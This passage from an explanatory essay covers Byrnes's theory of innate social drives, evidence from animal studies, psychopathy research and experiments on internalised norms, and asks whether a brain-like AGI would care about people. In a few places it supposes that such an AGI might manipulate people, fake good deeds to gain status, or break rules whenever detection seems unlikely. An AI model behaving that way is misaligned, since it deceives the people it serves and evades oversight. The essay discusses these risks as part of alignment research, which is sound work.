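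This supports the general idea of an inborn social drive, but wanting company is different from caring about one's companions, since even a con man can hate being alone. Byrnes attributes loneliness to a different circuit from the one behind sympathy and approval.

Experiments on rats come closer to sympathy. Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015) let rats choose between two arms of a maze, and the rats tended to choose the arm that also gave food to a partner. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats would open a door to free a stranger trapped in a tube only if it belonged to a strain they had lived with. Rats raised from birth with another strain later freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. This looks like a friend-or-enemy setting that rats learn from experience. But the rats that opened the door may have wanted company. Byrnes also accepts that a rat might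 simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, without sharing its feelings.

Prairie voles console each other when distressed. James Burkett and colleagues (2016) gave prairie voles mild electric shocks and then returned them to their companions, which groomed them more than usual. Blocking the hormone oxytocin in one region of the companions' brains stopped the extra grooming. Meadow voles, a closely related but less sociable species, didn't console each other.

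The evidence on pride and shame comes from studies of people. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues (2017) described 25 acts and traits to more than 2,000 people in 16 countries. Some participants rated how highly they would think of a person with each one, and others rated how proud they would be if it were true of themselves. The two sets of ratings rose and fell together, with an average correlation within countries of about 0.8 out of a possible 1. A later study found a similar match between shame and other people's disapproval in 15 small-scale societies. In an experiment led by Theresa Robertson (2018), even people who had contributed generously to a group game felt more ashamed if the others excluded them.

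These findings fit Approval Reward well, since pride and shame seem to follow what other people think. They don't show that this link is inborn, because people also learn from those around them what to be proud of. The lost-wallet study adds evidence from real behaviour. A key in the wallet made employees more likely to contact an owner they had never met, which sympathy explains more easily than fear or dependence does.

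### Which parts are conjecture

None of this evidence shows that the circuit Byrnes describes exists. He is confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors that extend them to absent people, and feels fairly good about the brief echo of another person's feelings. He calls the rest, including the friend-or-enemy switch and how approval arises from it, speculative and "oversimplified at best".

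Nobody has found the neurons for the person signal or the friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes guesses that the person signal is in the same part of the hypothalamus where Liu and colleagues found their isolation neurons. The Scientist's *Mapping the neural circuit of social avoidance* cites one study that located an area for aggression in the mouse hypothalamus and another on a hypothalamic circuit for learning from bad social experiences. These studies make a switch for enemies somewhat plausible, but neurons that make a mouse attack are only weak evidence for a switch that turns sympathy into spite. Byrnes also couldn't find evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

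The theory is also difficult to test by observing behaviour. A reader of *Social drives 1* listed cases that it didn't seem to fit, including private guilt, envy of a friend's success and compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes had an answer for each. He suggested that envy is frustration at not having something, and that an enemy can seem like a friend for a second or two while one is looking at his wounds. When the reader proposed experiments to check these answers, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain the results whatever they were. He would rather have a complete map of the connections in a brain. Results like Sznycer's therefore give Byrnes's particular circuit little support, because he could probably have explained the opposite results too.

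### Could empathy be a by-product of learning?

Beren Millidge thinks sympathy needs no special circuit. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he points out that a brain can't experience every situation, so it has to guess how rewarding a new one will be from its resemblance to old ones. Nadia's thought of Sam in pain resembles her thought of herself in pain, because learning the idea of pain separately for each person would be wasteful. So the thought of his pain carries some of the badness of her own. Evolution may later have strengthened this effect for family and weakened it for rivals. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* similarly proposes that people use the same circuits to predict others' feelings and their own, and so feel what they predict unless something blocks it.

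If Millidge is right, an AI with a completely selfish reward function might still come to care about people. Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that learning would soon correct the spillover. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, which looks similar, until she tastes it. Similarly, suppose Nadia as a baby expects a reward of 4 when she sees someone else get a hug. She feels no hug, so the reward prediction error is −4. If each error lowers her expectation by a fifth, it falls to 3.2, then 2.56, and is below 0.05 after 20 hugs.

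One reader objected that the baby's expectation is often correct, since small children do better when the people around them are happy, and being nice to people is still useful in most situations later on. Byrnes replied that we drop childhood habits when our circumstances change. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. If the objection were right, sympathy would also be just another form of dependence, and it would give way whenever exploiting someone was more useful.

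Byrnes's and Millidge's theories are similar. Both rely on the resemblance between one's own feelings and other people's, though Byrnes's circuit adds a pause in learning to protect the resulting sympathy from correction. Millidge accepts that evolution has adjusted this sympathy. The difference between prairie voles and meadow voles suggests that it has, since both species presumably learn in much the same way. The two theories still differ on whether sympathy would last without protection from correction, and I think Byrnes has the better argument.

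Mirror neurons are a more popular explanation of empathy. Researchers in Parma found these cells in macaques in the early 1990s. They fire both when a monkey does something, such as grasping a peanut, and when it sees someone else do it. Millidge argues that any good learner would develop cells for grasping in general, so we needn't assume they evolved to produce empathy. Recognising a feeling also doesn't determine how we react to it. A reader of Byrnes's essay described chuckling while picturing an opponent's dismay after a surprise comeback in a strategy game.

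### Wanting what others want, and wanting status

Kaj Sotala's theory is about what people want rather than how they feel. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), he argues that we constantly simulate each other in order to cooperate. For example, two people carrying a table can work out who should take which end without speaking. Sotala suggests that caring about someone requires only one more mechanism, which makes it rewarding when the simulated person gets what they want. He has no interest in ball-jointed dolls himself, for instance, but likes to think of a friend enjoying her collection.

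Preference fulfilment describes some kinds of caring better than Sympathy Reward does. If Sam wants to finish a painful marathon, Nadia would try to pull him off the course if she were moved by sympathy alone, but would cheer him on if she wanted his preferences fulfilled. Byrnes agrees that sympathy alone would motivate us to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks, and thinks that Approval Reward usually prevents this because people would hate us for it.

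Sotala infers that an AI able to understand what people want would already have most of what it needs to be kind. But it might still not care about them. In his example, a servant has to simulate a despot's wishes to avoid punishment but may still hate him. Sotala also worries that such an AI might care about the preferences of only one person or a small group.

Another possibility is that people have an innate drive for status, and that kindness and honesty are ways to get it. Sznycer's results fit this theory about as well as they fit Byrnes's. When Nadia brings her boss good news, a drive for status would reward her with the prospect of rising in the boss's opinion, whereas with Approval Reward the boss's pleasure is enough. Byrnes considers the difference minor because both theories predict nearly the same behaviour in people. It could matter more for a machine, because an agent that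 wanted high status as a future result would have a reason to fake good deeds, while one that also felt ashamed of the faking would have a reason not to.

### Looking away, dehumanisation and spite

Nadia won't feel sympathy for Sam if she isn't thinking about him, doesn't see him as a person, or believes he is fine. She will feel little if he seems unimportant to her, and if he becomes an enemy, she will enjoy his distress.

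Sympathy can even give her a motive to create these conditions. Sam's sadness is unpleasant for her, and she can end that feeling by cheering him up or by not answering his calls. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. A person may pick up a single wrapper to make a spot pleasant again, but will probably walk away from a dumpster's worth of rubbish. He is more puzzled that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He thinks part of the answer is that people are proud of being compassionate. He also thinks that anxiety pulls their attention back, and that love, a separate drive, keeps them close.

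In Byrnes's model, dehumanisation (regarding people as less than human) keeps the person signal from turning on, as when a slave owner thinks of the people he owns as tools. Millidge notes that mass killings usually follow a long period of dehumanising propaganda, which suggests that the killers had some sympathy to overcome. He also describes a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Both groups at first responded with empathy to people on either side, but within the same recording their response to the other side weakened and their response to their own side grew.

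Spite can make people cruel, not merely ruthless. People sometimes ruin themselves for revenge, and their friends may admire them for it. The drives that keep most of us from exploiting our neighbours could therefore also help explain feuds and massacres.

Distance also weakens sympathy. In the table of invented numbers, the stranger in the news lowered Nadia's reward by only 0.05. People don't add up their sympathy across victims. If Nadia did, 10,000 such strangers would total 500, or 125 times what she feels about Sam. One child with a name and a face can move people more than statistics about thousands. In Byrnes's view, reading about a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the sights and sounds that trigger the circuit. Animals can get less sympathy for similar reasons, especially if they don't have expressive faces. People can also feel sympathy for things that probably feel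 nothing, such as teddy bears. Byrnes counts Google engineer Blake Lemoine's concern for the chatbot LaMDA as an example.

Some philosophers think empathy is a poor basis for morality. In *Against Empathy*, Jesse Prinz argues that its biases can make it harmful and that moral judgments rest on other emotions, such as anger and disgust. *How the case against empathy overreaches* (2023) replies that this kind of argument draws too strong a conclusion from evidence about how empathy usually works. In *Does empathy have limits*, the psychologists Daryl Cameron, Michael Inzlicht and William Cunningham say they think empathy's apparent limits reflect choices between competing goals. If so, people could extend their empathy further than they usually do, though they would need some other motive to make the effort.

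### A reward function without social drives

A brain-like AGI would not have these drives by default, because it would have only the drives that its reward function gave it. It could understand sadness very well and use that knowledge to comfort or manipulate people, but nothing would make their sadness bad in itself to the AGI. Millidge's theory offers some hope that sympathy would appear anyway, but learning would probably correct it. An AGI in a data centre might also have less in common with Nadia than Sam does, so there would be less spillover to begin with. Today's language models show some signs of wanting approval because they learned to imitate people who want it, but a brain-like AGI would not get its abilities from imitation. Its programmers would have to write Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into the code, and Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to do this.

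## People with weak social drives: what psychopathy shows

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI without social drives that we could test, but some people seem to have unusually weak social drives. If these drives keep most of us from being ruthless, people with weak ones should learn and plan about as well as anyone else but exploit others more. If people were restrained only by their dependence on others and a lack of opportunity, those with weak drives should exploit others no more than their neighbours do, since they face the same police and need the same help.

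The usual test case is psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. The argument that psychopathy shows the importance of social drives has four premises:

1. People with psychopathy have weak social drives.
2. They otherwise learn, understand and plan normally.
3. They exploit other people more than most of us do.
4. Their weak social drives explain why, and not something else about them.

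### Measuring psychopathy

In 1941 the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described patients who seemed charming and sane but felt no remorse and could not love anyone. He did not think all such people were criminals. The psychologist Robert Hare later drew on Cleckley's description for the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, now the standard measure in prisons. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, such as superficial charm, lack of remorse and impulsivity. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 out of 40.

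A total score on the checklist is a weak measure of how much someone cares about others. Three items deal directly with callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. Someone who got no points for those but full marks on the other 17 would score 34 out of 40. Such a person may not exist, but two people with the same score can have quite different motives. The checklist also gives points for juvenile delinquency and for committing many kinds of crime, so part of the link between high scores and crime comes from the scoring itself.

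Psychopathy differs from antisocial personality disorder, a psychiatric diagnosis that depends more on conduct, such as repeated lying, fighting and lawbreaking. According to *Kan psykopati behandles* (2012), a Norwegian article on treatment, 50–80% of prisoners meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, but only 15–25% meet those for psychopathy.

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy. The figure was 1.2% in studies that used a version of Hare's checklist and 5.4% in the others, which mostly used questionnaires. The 1.2% estimate is itself uncertain (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.7%). Rates were higher among men (7.9%) than women (2.9%). The rate was 12.9% among managers and other employees of certain organisations,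 but those samples included only 668 people.

Psychopathy is much more common in prison than outside it. In the North American samples that Sanz-García and colleagues cite, 15.7% of male prisoners and 10.3% of female prisoners met the threshold for psychopathy. But most people with psychopathy are probably not in prison. Suppose 100 of every 15,000 adults are prisoners, and 16 of those prisoners have psychopathy. If 1.2% of the other 14,900 adults have it, that is about 179 people, or 11 for every one in prison. Some of the 179 may be criminals who haven't been caught, and others may treat people badly without breaking the law. But many probably behave tolerably well because they don't want to lose their jobs or their freedom. If so, dependence on others and a lack of opportunity restrain many people whose sympathy is weak.

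### Other people's distress

In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris describes a 1997 experiment in which the psychologist James Blair and colleagues showed pictures to men with and without psychopathy. They measured how well each man's skin conducted electricity, because skin conducts better when emotion makes a person sweat slightly. The men with psychopathy responded less than the others to crying faces, but they responded normally to threatening pictures, such as a coiled snake and a shark's mouth, and to neutral ones, such as a rolling pin. We would expect this pattern if their sympathy was weak but their emotions in general were not, although a skin response is only an indirect sign of what someone feels.

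Autism is a useful comparison because people often describe both it and psychopathy as a lack of empathy. *Examining the Genetic and Environmental Associations between Autistic Social and Communication Deficits* (O'Nions, Tick and colleagues, 2015) cites experiments suggesting that the two groups' social difficulties differ. Suppose Sam is miserable but says he is fine. An autistic friend might believe him and be upset to learn the truth later, while a friend with psychopathy might notice at once and take the opportunity to ask him for a loan.

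Alice Jones and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2010. Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they cared less about the victims of aggression, but they could take another person's perspective. Autistic boys had trouble with perspective-taking but cared about victims roughly as much as other boys did. People can therefore understand others well without caring about them, or care about them despite having trouble understanding them. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* adds that people with psychopathy don't seem to have trouble working out what others think, as long as the task doesn't involve emotion.

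### Evidence from twins

Twin studies suggest that this lack of concern is partly innate. Researchers who study children measure callous-unemotional traits, which include feeling little guilt and having little concern for other people's feelings. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) analysed 8,958 pairs of twins in England and Wales, whose mothers rated them at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16.

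Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes matter, identical twins should therefore be more alike. At age seven, the correlation between twins' scores was 0.65 for identical pairs and 0.35 for fraternal ones. The gap reflects half the effect of genes, so doubling it gives a rough estimate of heritability:

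2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.60

This means genetic differences explain about 60% of the variation in these children's scores. A fuller analysis, which separated each child's underlying level from temporary changes, gave 76.5%. Genetic differences also explained 43.6% of the variation in how the traits changed as the children grew up. Essi Viding, who worked on this study, had earlier found a heritability of 67% in seven-year-olds, according to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*.

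High heritability does not mean that upbringing has no effect. Takahashi and colleagues cite adoption studies in which the children of antisocial biological parents were at greater risk of callous traits, even when adopted at birth, but warm adoptive parents reduced this risk. Twin studies don't show how the genes work. The genes might weaken a social drive, or they might make a child fearless, so that a parent's anger teaches the child less. The scores also came from mothers, who may overestimate how alike their identical twins are.

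### Knowing right from wrong

If people with psychopathy misbehaved because they didn't know right from wrong, we could learn little about motives from them. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, tested whether they know the difference. The study, in the Netherlands, compared 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 men from the general population. Each man considered 21 moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless he diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, he can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

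All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance, such as by diverting the trolley, than through physical contact. The men with psychopathy did not differ significantly from the others in how often they endorsed either kind of harm. Cima and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend, and again found no significant difference.

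A group of 14 is too small to rule out a modest difference, but larger samples also suggest that any difference is small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. People with more psychopathic traits were slightly more willing to harm one person to save several (a correlation of 0.16), and their moral reasoning was slightly less mature (0.10). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that psychopathy accounts for, which is about 2.6% for people's choices and 1% for their reasoning.

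Some studies have found more specific differences. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathic traits did affect moral judgments when researchers asked separately about physical harm and emotional distress. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which researchers asked some people whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. Both personal standards and beliefs about society's standards seemed to contribute to the link between psychopathy and answers to moral dilemmas. Saying that people with psychopathy "know right from wrong" therefore slightly overstates their knowledge, but gaps this small could hardly explain a life of fraud or violence.

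The claim that psychopaths "don't care" is also less certain than it sounds, because the dilemmas tested what people said, not what moved them. Cima and colleagues inferred a lack of caring from the men's crimes and weak emotional responses. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) came closer to separating moral judgment from motivation. People with high psychopathic traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable.

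### Impulsivity and low arousal

The hardest premise to establish is that weak social drives explain psychopaths' bad behaviour, because psychopathy also involves impulsivity and thrill-seeking. An ideal experiment would remove only a person's social drives, but psychopathy affects an unknown number of other traits.

Low arousal may link these traits. Byrnes thinks people with psychopathy have chronically low arousal, which makes them bored and eager for excitement. In his proposed reward circuit, arousal also multiplies the effect of other people's feelings. If Nadia's arousal had been 0.1 instead of 0.8 when Sam failed his exams, her reward would have been −0.5 instead of −4, even with Sam just as close a friend. Low arousal could therefore make her both indifferent to Sam and restless at work.

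The evidence for generally low arousal is mixed. When Cima and colleagues gave participants a stressful task, the stress hormone cortisol rose in both comparison groups but not significantly in the men with psychopathy. This fits Byrnes's explanation, but Blair's participants with psychopathy responded normally to snakes and sharks, which suggests a more specific problem. Impulsivity may also be less central to psychopathy than its place on the checklist implies. Laboratory tests of how well people can stop themselves from acting show only a small link with psychopathy.

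Low arousal could lead to more crime even in someone with ordinary sympathy if it made punishment less frightening. Suppose that in the lying example, where honesty is worth 9, an agent feels punishment at a quarter of its normal strength, so that detection is worth −5 instead of −20. Lying is then worth

12(1 − p) − 5p = 12 − 17p

which is more than 9 whenever p is below about 17.6%, compared with 9.4% for an agent that feels punishment fully. At a 15% risk the less fearful agent will lie and the other will not, although neither gives any weight to honesty itself. Some of the crimes of people with psychopathy may therefore come from misjudging or ignoring risk, and a careful ruthless agent would not commit them.

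### Early damage to the prefrontal cortex

Brain injury can also lead to similar conduct. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities but behaved very badly towards other people, and neither improved with treatment. They made decisions with little regard for the consequences, and their bodies responded abnormally to the prospect of punishment.

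People who suffer such damage as adults often behave badly too, but they usually still know the rules. Anderson's two patients, unlike the offenders Cima and colleagues tested, reasoned poorly about moral and social questions, apparently because the injury had kept them from learning how to.

Byrnes assigns the prefrontal cortex to the brain's learning subsystem and innate drives to its steering subsystem. If he is right, the injury may have spared the patients' social drives but prevented them from learning what would trigger those drives. A person might have a working drive that makes hurting others unpleasant and still fail to see that a particular act will hurt someone. So callous behaviour alone doesn't show that a drive is missing. We can't conclude much more from only two patients, whose planning was also impaired.

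### Is psychopathy one condition?

Some critics doubt that the diagnosis identifies a distinct kind of person. The philosopher of science Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen suggests on Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, that psychopathy may not exist as a condition. He compares it with multiple personality disorder, which psychiatrists have since redefined. Larsen thinks Cleckley's original patients included traumatised war veterans, people with addictions and women who had only broken the social norms of 1950s Georgia. He also says that people with high checklist scores reoffend at nearly the same rate as other offenders and benefit just as much from treatment.

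Evidence from brain scans of psychopathy is less consistent than many reviews suggest. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, Larsen describes a study conducted with Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths and Emma Alcott that catalogued 791 results from research on brain structure since 2000. Of these, 64.1% showed no significant link with psychopathy, but review articles reported an average of only about 9% null results.

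The other 35.9% of results, or about 284, are still far more than the 40 or so we would expect by chance if each test had a 5% false-positive rate. But Larsen notes that these results often point in opposite directions, and that drug use, medication or head injuries might explain them. Researchers may also be less likely to publish null results. All this is little evidence for or against Byrnes's theory, because ordinary brain scans can't pick out the small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that the theory depends on.

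Sackris objects on more philosophical grounds that the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgment, so psychopathy can't consist of damage to it. This is compatible with the argument from social drives, which requires only that part of the reward function respond to other people. The argument also predicts that people with weak social drives will judge right and wrong much as others do, so Larsen's point that studies find no moral incapacity supports it.

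The argument also doesn't depend on psychopathy being a single condition. Height affects who can reach a high shelf, even though there is no natural boundary between short and tall people. Sanz-García and colleagues think the evidence generally favours treating psychopathy as an extreme of normal personality. If people vary in how much they care about others, we can still ask whether those who care less exploit others more.

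Larsen's claims about empathy are more damaging, because the argument assumes that people with psychopathy care less about others. He says on Big Brains that empathy studies find no differences between people with high and low checklist scores. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Larsen, Sonya McLaren, Griffiths and Jalava, which covered empathy assessments and tests of recognising emotions. People can recognise sadness without minding it, as the comparison with autism shows, so someone with weak sympathy could still score normally on a recognition test. Many studies also compare prisoners with other prisoners, who may themselves have less sympathy than average. But if better tests of caring also found no difference, psychopathy would no longer be evidence that weak social drives make people exploit others.

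### A capable agent without social drives

Psychopathy is a reason to doubt that understanding people, or knowing what they consider wrong, makes an agent care about them. It also fits Byrnes's view that an agent can be capable without social drives.

People with psychopathy are only a partial model of a brain-like AGI without social drives. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* predicts that an AGI without Approval Reward would seem psychopathic to ordinary people, but describes actual sociopaths as only "a bit more like that (in certain ways)". Their social drives may be weak rather than absent. Many are vain, which suggests that they still enjoy admiration even if they feel little sympathy. They also grow up among people who try to teach them to behave, and they are a small minority in societies where most people will enforce the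 rules.

We also can't use the behaviour of people with psychopathy to predict how often a machine would misbehave. Byrnes thinks their laziness and impulsivity come from the particular way the condition arises in human brains, and he doesn't expect an AGI to share them. A patient machine that took punishment seriously might have a much better record than they do, because it would break the rules only when the risk was low enough.

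Most people with psychopathy are probably not in prison, but that isn't reassuring about AI, because they still need employers, customers and friends, and a sufficiently capable machine might not.

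## Internalised norms: knowing a rule and being moved by it

People with psychopathy can usually tell right from wrong, so knowing the rules isn't enough to make someone follow them. Most people also seem to come to value many of the rules they grow up with as ends in themselves, and follow them even when breaking them would be safe and profitable.

A social norm is a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow, such as waiting in line. *How we learn social norms* describes internalisation as following a norm from a motive of one's own, without needing to be watched or punished. People who have internalised a norm follow it even when people around them don't, and they tend to get upset when someone breaks it.

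### Three drivers at a red light

Petra, Owen and Lucia all stop at the same red light on their way to work. Petra stops because there is a camera. Owen has stopped there so often that he brakes without thinking. Lucia stops because driving through would feel wrong. All three know the rule, but knowing it doesn't make anyone stop. It mainly helps them predict what other drivers are likely to do.

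Their motives are easier to see if the city removes the camera and each of them reaches the light late at night, in a hurry, with nobody around. Petra drives through. Owen brakes as usual, but once he notices that the road is empty he drives on and thinks no more about it. Lucia waits, or feels guilty if she doesn't. She might still drive through to get an injured child to hospital, because an internalised norm makes a plan that breaks it less appealing, but a large enough benefit can outweigh that.

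Knowing a norm improves the probabilities P in the formula for consequentialist planning, since it helps a person predict how others will react, whereas internalising the norm changes the values V. Freiberger (2017), for example, writes in *Conform to the norm* that after moving to England she found she couldn't jump a queue. Jumping one would save her time and usually bring no more than a few tuts, but the mere idea is painful to her.

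### Watching Ahmed queue for ice cream

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes also uses a queue to separate knowledge from motivation. He imagines an observer with no social drives who sees a man called Ahmed standing in line. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds him standing there. If the observer wants ice cream too, they now know one way to get it. If they later discover that pushing in at the front works better, they will push in, because they have learned what happens in queues without learning that they ought to join one.

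Most people would learn the same facts and also feel some pull to behave as others do. The pull depends on what they think of Ahmed. Byrnes points out that people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. He also thinks 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds. He attributes the pull mainly to Approval Reward.

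An observer who understood Ahmed's mind perfectly could still lack this motive. Hunters often work out what an animal wants so they can kill it. The example shows that watching other people follow a rule wouldn't be enough to give an agent a sense of obligation, but it doesn't prove that an agent without social drives could never acquire one from experience.

### How a capacity to internalise norms could evolve

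It seems odd that evolution would produce people like Lucia. Petra follows the rule only when it benefits her, so she should do better than Lucia.

In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) used computer simulations to find out when a capacity to internalise norms would spread. Their simulated people live in groups and decide whether to join in collective work and whether to punish free riders, who share the benefits without contributing. According to NIMBioS, the research institute where Gavrilets worked, this work includes struggles against nature, such as hunting or driving off predators, and competition with other groups.

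Each person chooses the action with the highest utility u. In simplified form:

u = (1 − η) × material payoff + η × value of following the norm

Here η is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person internalises norms, and it depends on their genes. At 0 the person cares only about material payoffs, and at 1 only about the norm. But natural selection acts only on material payoffs, because people with higher payoffs have more children. At the start of the simulations, norms don't influence anyone's choices.

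Suppose that joining a hunt costs Ana 3 and raises her own share of the meat by 1, so she ends up 2 worse off than if she had stayed at home. If following the norm has a value of 4, joining changes her utility by

(1 − η) × (−2) + η × 4 = 6η − 2

She will join if η is above 1/3. If staying at home also carries an expected punishment of 1.5, joining leaves her only 0.5 worse off materially, and she will join if η is above 1/9. A modest threat can therefore be enough to make someone with a modest conscience join, even if neither the threat nor her conscience would be enough alone.

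Ana's conscience can leave her worse off than her neighbours, but it helps her group. If nobody punishes free riders and she joins the hunt anyway, a neighbour who gets the same share without hunting ends up 3 better off than her, so selection within the group works against her. But she avoids punishment in groups that do punish, and groups with many people like her bring home more food, win more conflicts and put less into punishing each other.

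Internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions in these simulations. It spread much more easily, and affected behaviour more, when the norm encouraged people to punish free riders. Norms that only encouraged people to take part had little effect. Kido and Takezawa's *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* extended the model and also found that norms favouring punishment promote internalisation. Most of Gavrilets and Richerson's simulated people ended up with an intermediate η, but some populations also contained a few people who would sacrifice anything for the group and a few whom norms didn't affect at all. NIMBioS compares these extremes to suicide bombers and psychopaths.

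However, groups in this model could punish every free rider, so it doesn't directly explain why people behave well when nobody can see them. In *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) simulated a world in which half of all actions go unseen and people know how likely others are to see them. Their internalisers do whatever most of their group does, even when it leaves them worse off, so they will also copy a majority that cheats.

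Internalisers were a minority in every simulation, and their average share ranged from almost zero to a third of the population. They still raised cooperation substantially, and the effect was strongest when they made up about 10%. Groups with many internalisers tended towards either very high or very low cooperation. Internalisers also helped cooperation spread when it was rare and last longer once it was common. Most of the extra cooperation came from other people, including those who cooperated only when someone was likely to see them.

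Simulations like these show that internalisation could have evolved this way, but not that it did. Their results also differ on how common it should be. Gavrilets and Richerson's results suggest that nearly everyone internalises norms to some degree, whereas a society in Odouard and colleagues' model can work well when most people don't.

### Joseph Henrich on copying what we don't understand

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks our respect for norms grew out of our dependence on learning from others. One of his examples is cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. A cook who stopped once the bitterness was gone would feel fine, but the remaining poison could harm the family over many years. Someone who skips every step they can't justify will do worse than someone who copies the others.

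Copying the majority is often sensible too. If 11 people independently judge which berry is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. Copying the majority also makes groups more different from each other. If 60% of one group cooperates and only 40% of another does, the first will drift towards full cooperation and the second towards none. More cooperative groups may then grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators.

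On this account, culture and genes shaped each other. *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions* (Richerson and Henrich, 2012) combines the theory's two halves. Once groups had norms and punished those who broke them, people who learned norms quickly and respected them had an advantage, so instincts for doing so could spread. This might explain why people cooperate with strangers they won't meet again, which Henrich (2003) describes as a puzzle for economists.

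Odouard and colleagues object that many norms require obvious sacrifices. A person may not know why cassava needs washing, but anyone can see that going to war is dangerous, so a habit of copying useful behaviour shouldn't lead people to fight. One answer is punishment. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* notes that when groups punish people who break norms, following the norms is in a person's own interest. But this explains only why people like Petra follow norms. To explain Lucia, we need some advantage in not calculating each time. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* lists two that researchers have suggested. Internalising a norm saves the effort of weighing pros and cons, and it helps people avoid temptations that would get them into trouble. However, it also makes them slower to adapt when circumstances change.

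### Waiting for green when nobody is watching

Many real people behave like Lucia. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants. Most had to move a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. Participants read that the rule was to wait for green, and that they would earn most by finishing as fast as possible. In the basic version, they were alone and anonymous, nobody punished them, and breaking the rule hurt no one.

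Following the rule cost participants about half their earnings, yet 70% of them waited. Among those who first answered questions checking that they understood this, 58% waited. In a more abstract version of the task, where a cross replaced the traffic light, 60% still waited. Their waiting in that version can't be a habit of obeying traffic lights, but it could be a more general habit of following instructions.

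Gächter and colleagues then added other reasons to wait. A participant who broke the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross and, in two versions, also risked losing all their money.

| Reasons to wait | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| Only the rule | 55% |
| The rule and the donation | 61% |
| The rule, the donation and a 10% risk of punishment | 62% |
| The rule, the donation and a 90% risk of punishment | 78% |

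Most of the people who waited under the strongest threat would probably have waited without it. But when people risked nothing by breaking the rule, 39% broke it, even though this took money from a charity.

To find out how firmly people held to the rule, the researchers asked other participants whether they would wait, depending on how many people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. About a fifth said they would wait whatever other people did or thought. Around 30% would never wait, and a similar share would wait only if enough others waited or disapproved of not waiting. The rest showed no consistent pattern.

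Gächter and colleagues count only the fifth of participants who follow the rule unconditionally as having an intrinsic respect for rules. This seems too strict a test of internalisation. People who wait when others disapprove of breaking the rule, even though those others can't see them, aren't afraid of punishment. They may have internalised a more general norm, such as doing one's part when others do theirs.

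This kind of motive weakens easily. In another experiment, participants could see circles that copied the moves of earlier participants. When all six circles ran the light, 55% of participants waited, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody else. Seeing even one person in a group of two or more break the rule lowered the share who waited by about 8 percentage points.

The stakes in these experiments were small, and a pointless rule is very different from a norm against fraud. There is some evidence that the two are related. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* describes an experiment in which 65 people followed or broke a costly rule about sorting balls, then reported die rolls about a week later. The more often people had followed the rule, the lower the rolls they claimed, but the correlation was modest (−0.29).

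### Honesty in 23 countries

If people learn norms from their society, they should behave differently in different societies. Gächter and Jonathan Schulz tested this in 2016 with 2,568 students in 23 countries. The students did the Zurich task, in which the highest claim earned 5 units of money, except that they rolled the die twice and were asked to report the first roll.

Gächter and Schulz compared the reports with an index of political fraud, tax evasion and corruption in each country. They used figures from 2003, at least eight years before the experiments, when the students were too young to have contributed much to any of these.

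| | Average claim |
|---|---|
| If everyone were honest | 2.50 |
| Students in countries with less rule-breaking | 3.17 |
| If everyone reported the better of two rolls | 3.47 |
| Students in countries with more rule-breaking | 3.53 |
| If everyone claimed the maximum | 5.00 |

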